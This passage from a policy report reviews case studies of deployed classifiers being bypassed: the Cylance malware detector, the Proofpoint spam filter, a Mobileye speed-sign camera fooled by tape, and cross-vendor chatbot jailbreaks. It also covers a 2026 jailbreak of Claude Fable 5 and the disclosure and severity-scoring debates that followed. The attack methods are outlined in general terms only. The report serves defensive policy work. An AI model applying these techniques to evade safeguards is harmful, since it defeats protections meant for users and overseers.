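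Successful attackers can also share what they find, which causes the largest error in any forecast based on a rate per attempt. At the production system's observed rate, a million attempts in a year would produce about five serious bypasses if nobody shared them. But if someone found the first bypass after 200,000 attempts and posted it online, everyone else could copy it, and the other 800,000 attempts could all succeed if it kept working. Even with an exactly correct estimate of the original rate, the developer would have predicted less than a hundred-thousandth of that year's successful attacks.

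## Case reports of deployed classifiers that were bypassed

Someone who bypasses a classifier that customers already depend on has to report the bypass, the vendor has to decide how serious the problem is, and the repair can cause new problems. Red teaming and statistics provide little information about these steps. Published cases since 2019 cover malware detection, spam filtering, driving and chatbots.

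### Cylance's malware detector, 2019

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance, used a neural network to classify program files as harmful or harmless. Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, found that the product was biased towards files from one video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Skylight's researchers added text from the game to known malware, which the product then usually classified as harmless.

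Skylight claimed that its bypass of Cylance's antivirus worked on over 83% of 384 malicious files, SecurityWeek reported. Cylance's own tests found that it worked 50% of the time. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes reports of software flaws, discusses both claims in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) and concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

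Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019. It withheld some details but gave the vendor no time to prepare a fix. Three days later, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced that it had fixed the scoring in its cloud service and would update the software on customers' computers over the next few days. It also rejected Skylight's description of the attack as a "universal" bypass, because the method defeated only one anti-malware component, and only in certain circumstances.

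To fix the bypass, Cylance added tampering checks to the program that reads each file, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. Skylight's Ashkenazy had expected a proper repair to take longer. In TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, he said Cylance would probably have to choose different features, retrain the model and validate it thoroughly, which is much more work than sending out a new virus signature.

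The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the reported text from working and to make similar attacks harder. It also thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features enough to bypass the classifier, although it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits such attacks. Neither its note nor BlackBerry Cylance's announcement gives a false alarm rate after the patch. If Cylance had favoured the game's files to prevent false alarms, the patch may have brought some of those alarms back.

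### Proofpoint's spam filter, 2019–2020

Proofpoint's Email Protection wrote spam scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Using only black-box access, two security researchers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, collected these scores and trained a copy of the classifier on them. By studying the copy, they learned how to write emails that the real filter would score favourably.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, lists versions up to 8 September 2019 as affected. NIST published the entry nearly seven months later, on 30 March 2020. Proofpoint's reply, *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), does not say when the company first heard of the attack.

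Proofpoint accepted that all versions of the product were affected but disputed the impact. It said the copied classifier detected only spam, not malware, and that most customers also used a newer system that updated its scoring continuously for each recipient. Proofpoint added that it changed its spam rules every five minutes, which should make a copy go out of date, but it did not report how quickly a copy would lose its value. It rated the flaw 3.7 on the industry's ten-point severity scale, which counts as low.

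Proofpoint offered settings changes instead of a new model. It advised customers to block mail to non-existent recipients, so that bounced messages would not carry scores back to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores from headers. Proofpoint reported that this would not make the filter less effective, but customers who used the scores to monitor the filter would lose that information. Hiding the scores makes the classifier harder to copy but does not make it more robust, and an attacker could still learn something from which messages arrive.

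### Mobileye's road-sign camera, 2020

Researchers at the security company McAfee first used specially designed stickers to attack a sign classifier of their own. They then tested the stickers against a Mobileye camera that read speed limit signs in two 2016 Tesla models. The camera almost immediately read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers kept removing stickers to see when the attack would fail, and ended with one piece of black tape about two inches long, which still worked.

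The misreading could affect the car's speed. With an early version of Tesla's cruise control, a driver could double-tap a lever to set the speed to the displayed limit. When the driver did this in the test, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. Steve Povolny, who led the McAfee team, told Dark Reading that he did not expect attackers to drive cars off the road this way (*Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*). McAfee called the work "highly academic".

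McAfee told Tesla about the attack on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, then published it in February 2020. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to repair the existing cameras, which therefore stayed vulnerable for as long as people drove those cars. Mobileye said newer versions handled these cases, and a 2020 car with the latest camera resisted the attack in McAfee's limited tests. The newest Teslas did not use Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed signs.

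A Mobileye spokesperson responded that altered signs like these can cause confusion, according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. If people also read the taped sign as 85, the tape would not count as an attack under Suggala and colleagues' definition, which requires the human answer to stay the same. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration, but it does not report what number they read.

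### Flaws that many products share

In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, that listed all classifiers trained by gradient descent as vulnerable, which includes nearly all neural networks. Vulnerability notes usually name a product, its vendor and a patch, but this one named none of these. Two of its four authors had written the earlier Cylance note, which described the Cylance flaw as one instance of a broader weakness.

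According to the note, an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always fool it with enough effort, which in known cases ranged from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time. This claim is too broad for attackers limited to very small changes, because certificates like Cohen and colleagues' can rule out success within a limited region. The centre knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended combining adversarial training, which makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee safety, with other layers of protection. It notified no vendors because the flaw was not specific to any product, and added that vendors seldom disclose which algorithms they use. Customers who read the note could therefore be unsure whether it applied to the product they had bought.

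Five years later, the centre published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) credits David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle with finding one each. The affected services included ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. The jailbreaks could get chatbots to give instructions for making weapons or writing malware, but the centre rated each as "low severity" on its own. It was more concerned that a single method worked on so many services.

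The centre notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first group had 50 days to respond and X had 17. According to the note, various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to stop the jailbreaks. However, its vendor entries contain only one statement, from DeepSeek, which called the matter a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's design. The centre had received no statement from the other six. The note includes no results from tests run after the changes, so it is weak evidence that they worked, and it gives no information about their side effects.

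### Claude Fable 5: from launch to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to trusted organisations because of its hacking ability, but has more safeguards. These include a probe and a separate classifier, arranged as in the production system that Anthropic tested earlier. If the safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

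Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges, including versions altered to resemble jailbreaks, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red teamers. This is somewhat closer to Mądry and colleagues' method than training on a single prepared set of attacks would be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs in one hacking benchmark, after an average of 27 turns.

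Amazon researchers soon found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic and hosted its models.

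On 12 June, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

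Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes the US government's use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a national security review. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described relations between Anthropic and the administration as a "fragile truce".

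### The dispute over severity

Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the method narrow and said the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had identified were simple and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models Anthropic tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

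If those tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they cover only the vulnerabilities in the report, so they are weaker evidence about what the same method might have obtained from Fable 5 on a harder target.

The government published much less about its reasoning. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. At least part of the government's objection therefore concerned Anthropic's conduct, which could not be assessed by measuring the jailbreak.

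CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, but Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. As of 26 June, CNAS still considered the severity contested, and the government had no established process for judging such reports. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon and other companies.

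### Claims about universal jailbreaks

On 12 June and again on 30 June, Anthropic stated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. According to the system card, however, many of the testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
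| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another method | One exploit of a Firefox vulnerability, some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
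| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short hacking tasks completed |

AISI's result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim. Its jailbreak worked on single questions about both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so it was not confined to one task. After two more days of work, AISI sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete long ones. The system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all hacking tasks. AISI had not found one by that standard, but it might have under a definition that counted answers to single questions.

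AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and AISI warned that the times its experts took did not measure the safeguards' relative strength. The six hours they needed for GPT-5.5 therefore can't be used to rank the two models. Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The classifiers withstood attacks for roughly that long on complete tasks, but only for hours on single questions.

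The bounty results have other limits. Participants had no programmatic access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back in this way. It completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards and 5% on Fable 5. This is strong evidence of improvement against that attacker. Another outside partner tried a fixed list of 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and got no harmful answers.

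These tests might not have revealed how the government would react to Amazon's report. The bounty tasks included building ransomware and compromising a target system, while Anthropic regarded what Amazon's researchers unlocked as routine defensive work. A red team could meet its goal of finding no universal jailbreak without reducing the chance of a narrow bypass that led to a suspension.

### The repair and its false alarms

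Anthropic had already given Fable 5 an unusually wide safety margin by setting its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A small disguise might therefore get one of these requests past the classifiers but not be enough to get a dangerous one through. This margin resembles the distance a linear classifier's score must keep from the decision threshold to withstand an attack.

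According to Anthropic's later account of the safeguards, the classifiers are meant to block malware development, exploit writing and the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. They are not meant to stop programmers from debugging or fixing simple flaws. Some low-risk work falls between these categories because it could help attackers or defenders, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow most of this work but blocks a large fraction of it as part of its safety margin.

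Anthropic believes Amazon's researchers had reached only the margin, but it still worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in their report. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

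The 99% figure applies only to the one known technique. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The repair may therefore block an answer from Fable 5 that the user then gets from the older model. That would be harmless if Anthropic is right about the severity, but it would also mean the repair reduced the risk very little.

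The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, which matters because attacks are probably a tiny share of coding requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 uses the technique and the new classifier wrongly flags an additional one in 1,000 harmless requests. It would then interrupt about 100 more harmless requests for every attack it stopped.

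Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, because the model was better at hacking. Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another recent model. It had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, which does not exclude less severe ones, such as the one it considered minor in June.

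### Weak points outside the classifier

Two of the older bypasses exploited choices that the vendors had made for their customers' convenience. Cylance gave special treatment to a game's files, and Proofpoint displayed its scores. A benchmark such as AutoAttack, which tests a classifier by itself, could have missed either problem. Mobileye's camera also needed less tampering than McAfee's experience with its own classifier had suggested, so results from one system may not hold for another product that does the same job.

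Experimenters can also agree on what counts as a successful attack before they start. In the Cylance, Proofpoint and Fable 5 cases, the vendor rated the problem as less serious than the finder or the government did, and there was no agreed test to settle the disagreement. Vendors have a commercial reason to downplay flaws, while security companies gain publicity from dramatic findings. An acceptance threshold that only the developer has agreed to would not resolve such a dispute, even if the developer measured the risk correctly.

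### Bypasses that nobody reports

Researchers found all of these bypasses, and none of the reports documents harm caused by a criminal who used one. Criminals may rarely have needed such methods, or they may have used them without anyone noticing. A malware author with a working bypass has good reason to keep it secret, and a vendor that discovers an attack can repair its classifier without telling the public. Outsiders who don't know that a product uses machine learning may also mistake a deliberate evasion for an ordinary error.

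Failed attacks are even less likely to become public. Fable 5's system card reports that the security company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed, but a team that spends a month failing to fool a spam filter probably publishes nothing. Published bypasses cannot be used to calculate a failure rate without a count of attempts, because a handful of them could come from a dozen serious attacks or from many thousands. Bypasses that are easy to explain, such as a strip of tape that makes a car speed up, probably also attract more coverage than equally important technical ones.

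The older cases are also poor evidence about adversarial training, because the vendors did not say they had trained their classifiers against attacks before the bypasses. Anthropic described such training for Fable 5, so that is the only case here for judging how adversarially trained classifiers perform in deployment. The main dispute in that case was whether the failure mattered.

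## How flaws in classifiers are reported and published

Someone who finds a way to bypass a classifier can tell the vendor, publish it, sell it or keep quiet. In software security, researchers and vendors argued for decades about which of these was responsible. Most now favour coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes later. Some AI developers have adopted parts of this practice, but it suits ordinary software bugs better than classifier flaws.

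### How coordinated disclosure works for software

ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard, sets out how vendors should receive reports and publish the results. Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a code library that a dozen photo programs use to open images. An attacker can exploit the bug with a specially made file and take control of the computer that opens it. Disclosure then usually runs like this:

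1. The researcher sends the library's developers a description of the bug and a file that triggers it. If she cannot reach them, or does not know which products contain the library, she can ask a coordinator for help. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988.
2. The developers open the file on a test machine, confirm the bug and rate its severity, which helps them decide how urgent it is.
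3. They correct the faulty code and check that the file no longer works.
4. Until the repair is ready, everyone involved keeps the bug secret. During this embargo, the coordinator may tell the makers of the photo programs, so that they can prepare their own updates.
5. The developers release the repair with an advisory, a public notice that lists the affected versions and tells users how to protect themselves. The researcher can then publish her findings and take the credit.

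The embargo matters because attackers react faster than most defenders can. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. The embargo also needs an agreed end, because a vendor could otherwise suppress a report by never repairing the bug.

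### Why classifier flaws fit the process badly

The file in this example triggers the bug every time, but a jailbreak may work on only three attempts in ten, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random. A vendor who tries such a jailbreak once has a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and needs nine attempts to be at least 95% sure of seeing it succeed. To check a repair, the vendor needs far more attempts. By the rule of three, about 300 attempts must all fail to support a claim that the success rate has fallen below 1%.

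The result can also depend on the version of the model and on whether the user accesses it through the developer's website or another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms either have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

A flaw that affects many vendors is harder to handle in a classifier than in a shared library. Programs that use the library contain the same faulty code, so one corrected version can repair them all. The same jailbreak may work on two companies' chatbots even if they share no code, and each company then has to develop and test its own repair. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Each additional company that hears about a jailbreak also increases the chance that it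 leaks before every company has finished its repair.

Even a successful repair may stop only the reported technique and leave dozens of other jailbreaks working. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

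There is also a theoretical reason to expect more bypasses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that NIST's Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Like Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters, the proof rules out perfect protection but gives a vendor no estimate of how long the next bypass will take to find.

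Weaknesses that remain after a classifier is repaired make publication riskier. An image file that exploits a flaw in a photo program is useless to an attacker once users have updated the program, but a jailbreak that has been blocked can still be a good starting point for a new one. The report can also be dangerous. A researcher can harmlessly demonstrate control of a computer by, for instance, making it open the calculator, but to demonstrate a jailbreak for chemical weapons, she may have to send the vendor the answers the classifier was meant to block.

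### What vendors accept and what researchers report

Many AI companies have no channel for receiving reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that the market research firm Gartner lists as suppliers of AI products. They searched the companies' websites, the main bounty platforms and a directory of the standard files that websites use to list security contacts. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and whether those companies accepted a report depended heavily on the type of flaw.

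| Type of flaw | Share of policies that accept reports |
|---|---|
| Breach of an ordinary security goal | 91% |
| Copying a model by querying it | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Invented facts | 17% |

A prompt that fools a safeguard classifier is both an adversarial example and a jailbreak, so a vendor might accept or reject the same report depending on which term it uses. The policies also seem to match the public record poorly. Piao and colleagues compared them with 320 incidents involving these vendors and found that most concerned harmful content, while the vendors concentrated on technical flaws. But the incidents come from a database that relies on journalists, users and researchers, who notice an offensive answer more easily than a stolen model.

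These figures cover written rules across a broad industry, including makers of data science tools and small applications. They do not show how companies treat the reports they receive. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as silent on AI flaws, but some of these vendors may accept reports of such flaws under their general security rules.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems, which belong to AI developers, security coordinators and public databases of AI incidents. Three allow anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields.

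Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had the red teamers among them file reports on real flaws they had found earlier. Many AI researchers did not know about the existing reporting channels, and even more did not know about coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center. People who find flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on them.

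Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI as a compromise, with six required fields and further questions that appear only if they are relevant to the flaw. The finder gets one machine-readable report, which she can download or send to several developers and coordinators at once. That would reduce the work of reporting a universal jailbreak, though each developer would still have to decide whether to act.

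The survey also served as design research for this tool, and the team included people from the CERT Coordination Center and Google. Twelve systems chosen for their prominence are also too few to estimate how common a rule is across the industry. The comparison is better evidence of what a finder encounters when trying to report one flaw to several organisations.

Academic researchers seldom say that they have used these channels. Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences for language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. They searched each one for signs of coordinated disclosure, such as the words "disclose" and "contact", and concluded that the field had not widely adopted the practice.

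Some teams may have notified a vendor without saying so in their papers, and a freely available research model may have no vendor to notify. Lent and colleagues also excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed, including some of the best-known work on jailbreaks. The survey is therefore better evidence of the habits of researchers in one academic field than of how often vendors learn of flaws in their products.

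### Bounty programmes and secrecy

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI have published principles for programmes that pay for safeguard bypasses and for those that only receive reports of them. According to Professional Security, they drew partly on AISI's experience as a judge in a public red-teaming competition. Developers should define the scope clearly enough that participants know what counts as success, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They should also deal with the weaknesses they find internally before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each a unique ID.

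The NCSC and AISI support such programmes but warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They leave several difficult questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where customers will use the model, and how public a programme should be.

As of August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave counted OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. SpaceXAI's bounty rules direct reports about model behaviour to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

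OpenAI and Anthropic run paid programmes for reporting jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Finders have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without its express consent. OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Longpre and colleagues list nine forms as allowing public disclosure, including forms from both companies, so a finder's right to publish depends on which of a company's programmes she uses.

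Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. If someone publishes a jailbreak before the developer fixes it, criminals can use it immediately, and any answer about weapons that it produced stays dangerous after the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for secrecy before a fix but object that the secrecy agreements have no end date. They also find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. If the agreement forbids this, the second developer's users remain exposed.

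Secrecy agreements can also deter people who find flaws. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has questioned why anyone would sign one to tell a company about its own flaws, especially without a guarantee of payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many jailbreakers publish on social media instead. They point to users of the forum Hacker News who criticised the terms of OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, but a few comments are weak evidence of how many skilled testers stay away.

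Anthropic sets looser terms for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anyone can submit one without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected vendors. The programme does not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure on Anthropic after the US government's action against the model. The subject matter may also explain it, because a software company can fix a vulnerability that Fable 5 reveals, but no comparable fix exists for a published weapon recipe. That is a reason to keep the model's answers secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the general technique after the jailbreak is fixed.

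Google argues that disclosure programmes are unsuited to jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found nowhere to describe a jailbreak's method and received no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's claim about fixes, since some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

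The two claims are compatible, because a developer may be able to block a known class of jailbreaks within days and still need years to make a model resist new ones. Google's argument is a fair reason not to promise payment for every jailbreak, since the supply may never run out, but it does little to justify having no address where a finder can report a dangerous one and get a reply.

Developers may also avoid reports because they fear liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a developer's records of its models' risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that a developer ignored a report for this reason.

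### Proposals for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to change their own programmes first. Secrecy agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. They could also notify governments and other affected developers. Programmes would run all year, cover hacking as well as weapons, and judge severity by published criteria.

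In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would do for jailbreaks much of what the CERT Coordination Center does for software. It would check finders' identities, accept reports all year and grade them by a common standard, with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo. Afterwards, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

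Jailbreak statistics would cover only the jailbreaks that people chose to report, so a model with more testers could look worse than one that is easier to jailbreak but that nobody tested.

Identity checks at the clearing house would help keep out criminals looking for jailbreaks, but they would also exclude finders who fear legal trouble and want to stay anonymous. A central store of working jailbreaks would be an attractive target for thieves. Unless the law required them to respond, developers could ignore the clearing house as easily as they ignore emails. FLARE-AI already sends reports into the CERT Coordination Center's process, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that this process also depends on developers' willingness to take part.

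CNAS proposes giving a similar job to the US government. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variations, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and authorise public disclosure. They could probably get developers' attention more easily than a non-profit could, but someone who finds a flaw might reasonably wonder whether an intelligence agency would keep a good jailbreak for its own use instead of publishing it.

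### Scales for severity

Any coordinator would need a common way to rate jailbreaks. Software vendors rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the ten-point scale on which Proofpoint rated its spam filter flaw 3.7. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. Its five levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

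The rater scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. It scores highest if the answers match an expert's work or greatly speed up an expert. Unreliable answers lower the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to tell good ones from bad.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
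- Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It gets full marks if it is public or might as well be, and 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

If the capability gain is 0, the rater stops and assigns level 0. Otherwise, the scores add up to a provisional level, which the rater may raise but not lower. The rater might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon. The rule against lowering it prevents a developer from agreeing to the scores and then arguing for a lower level, though the developer can still influence the level by scoring the axes low.

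Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a higher rating. If a model finds it today, the capability gain is 0, because every vulnerability scanner detects it. The same model behaviour can therefore receive a lower level in a later assessment, since the floor limits a rater's discretion only within one assessment.

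This scale rates a jailbreak by what it adds to attackers' existing options, which can differ greatly from the damage they could do with it. As freely available models get better at hacking, jailbreaks of guarded models will receive lower ratings even if hacking becomes more dangerous overall. Anthropic says eight other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so the draft scale would probably put that bypass at level 0. A government that did not trust Anthropic's comparison would have no reason to accept the rating either.

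Because discoverability counts toward a jailbreak's score, the score can rise when a finder publishes a technique she had kept confidential, even though the model hasn't changed. The higher score correctly reflects the increased danger, but a low score may depend on the finder keeping the technique confidential and on nobody else discovering it.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a closely related scale. The scale is meant to give developers a common measure for attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, as Kumari reports in *Explained*. Raters score each of four axes from 0 to 3, then combine the scores into a rating from low to critical, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain carries the most weight and limits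 the effect of the other axes. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

CNAS had proposed its own four axes in June. Most of them correspond to axes on the other two scales.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger added by the answers | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of tasks | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
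| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Part of diffusion |
| Ease of obtaining it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Length of task it survives | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

A jailbreak's depth is whether it works for only one question or keeps working through a long conversation or a task with many steps. This difference can matter to an attacker. According to CNAS, AISI jailbroke Fable 5 in single-turn conversations within hours but took days to extend the jailbreak to tasks with many steps. Anthropic's and the Forum's scales would have to measure depth indirectly, through the capability gain or the effort needed.

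None of these scales has a separate axis for the number of companies affected. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI flaws, does count them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses the formula

$$\text{score}=10\,(0.25V+0.15M+0.30R+0.30F)$$

where $V$ is the share of vendors affected, $M$ the share of models, $R$ the share of forbidden subjects to which the technique can be adapted, and $F$ the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. One that affects a single vendor and 2 of the 10 models, cannot be adapted and has the same fidelity scores 3.2.

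0DIN's formula doesn't account for capability gain, so the first jailbreak would score 6.95 even if every answer were in a public library, and the second would score 3.2 even if it revealed something no other tool could. 0DIN's score is therefore more useful for deciding how many vendors to notify, and Anthropic's is more useful for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

Experience with CVSS suggests that a single score is a poor basis for deciding what to repair first. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, or whether attackers can reach the affected system. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a decision procedure called SSVC. Jailbreak scales omit similar information, even though the same jailbreak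 is much more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems than in one that answers customers' questions about deliveries.

The remaining dispute is over who should do the rating. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, and suggests that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, should own it instead. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws, so he is not neutral on who should own the scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep grading reports if finders could appeal to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often it overruled one.

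## How quickly classifiers are repaired

Software and medical device makers already work to deadlines for repairing flaws. Some of these deadlines tightened in 2026 because AI helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster. The deadlines are the closest thing to a norm for how quickly a vendor should repair a classifier once it accepts that a bypass is serious, although they were not designed for jailbreaks or road signs altered with tape.

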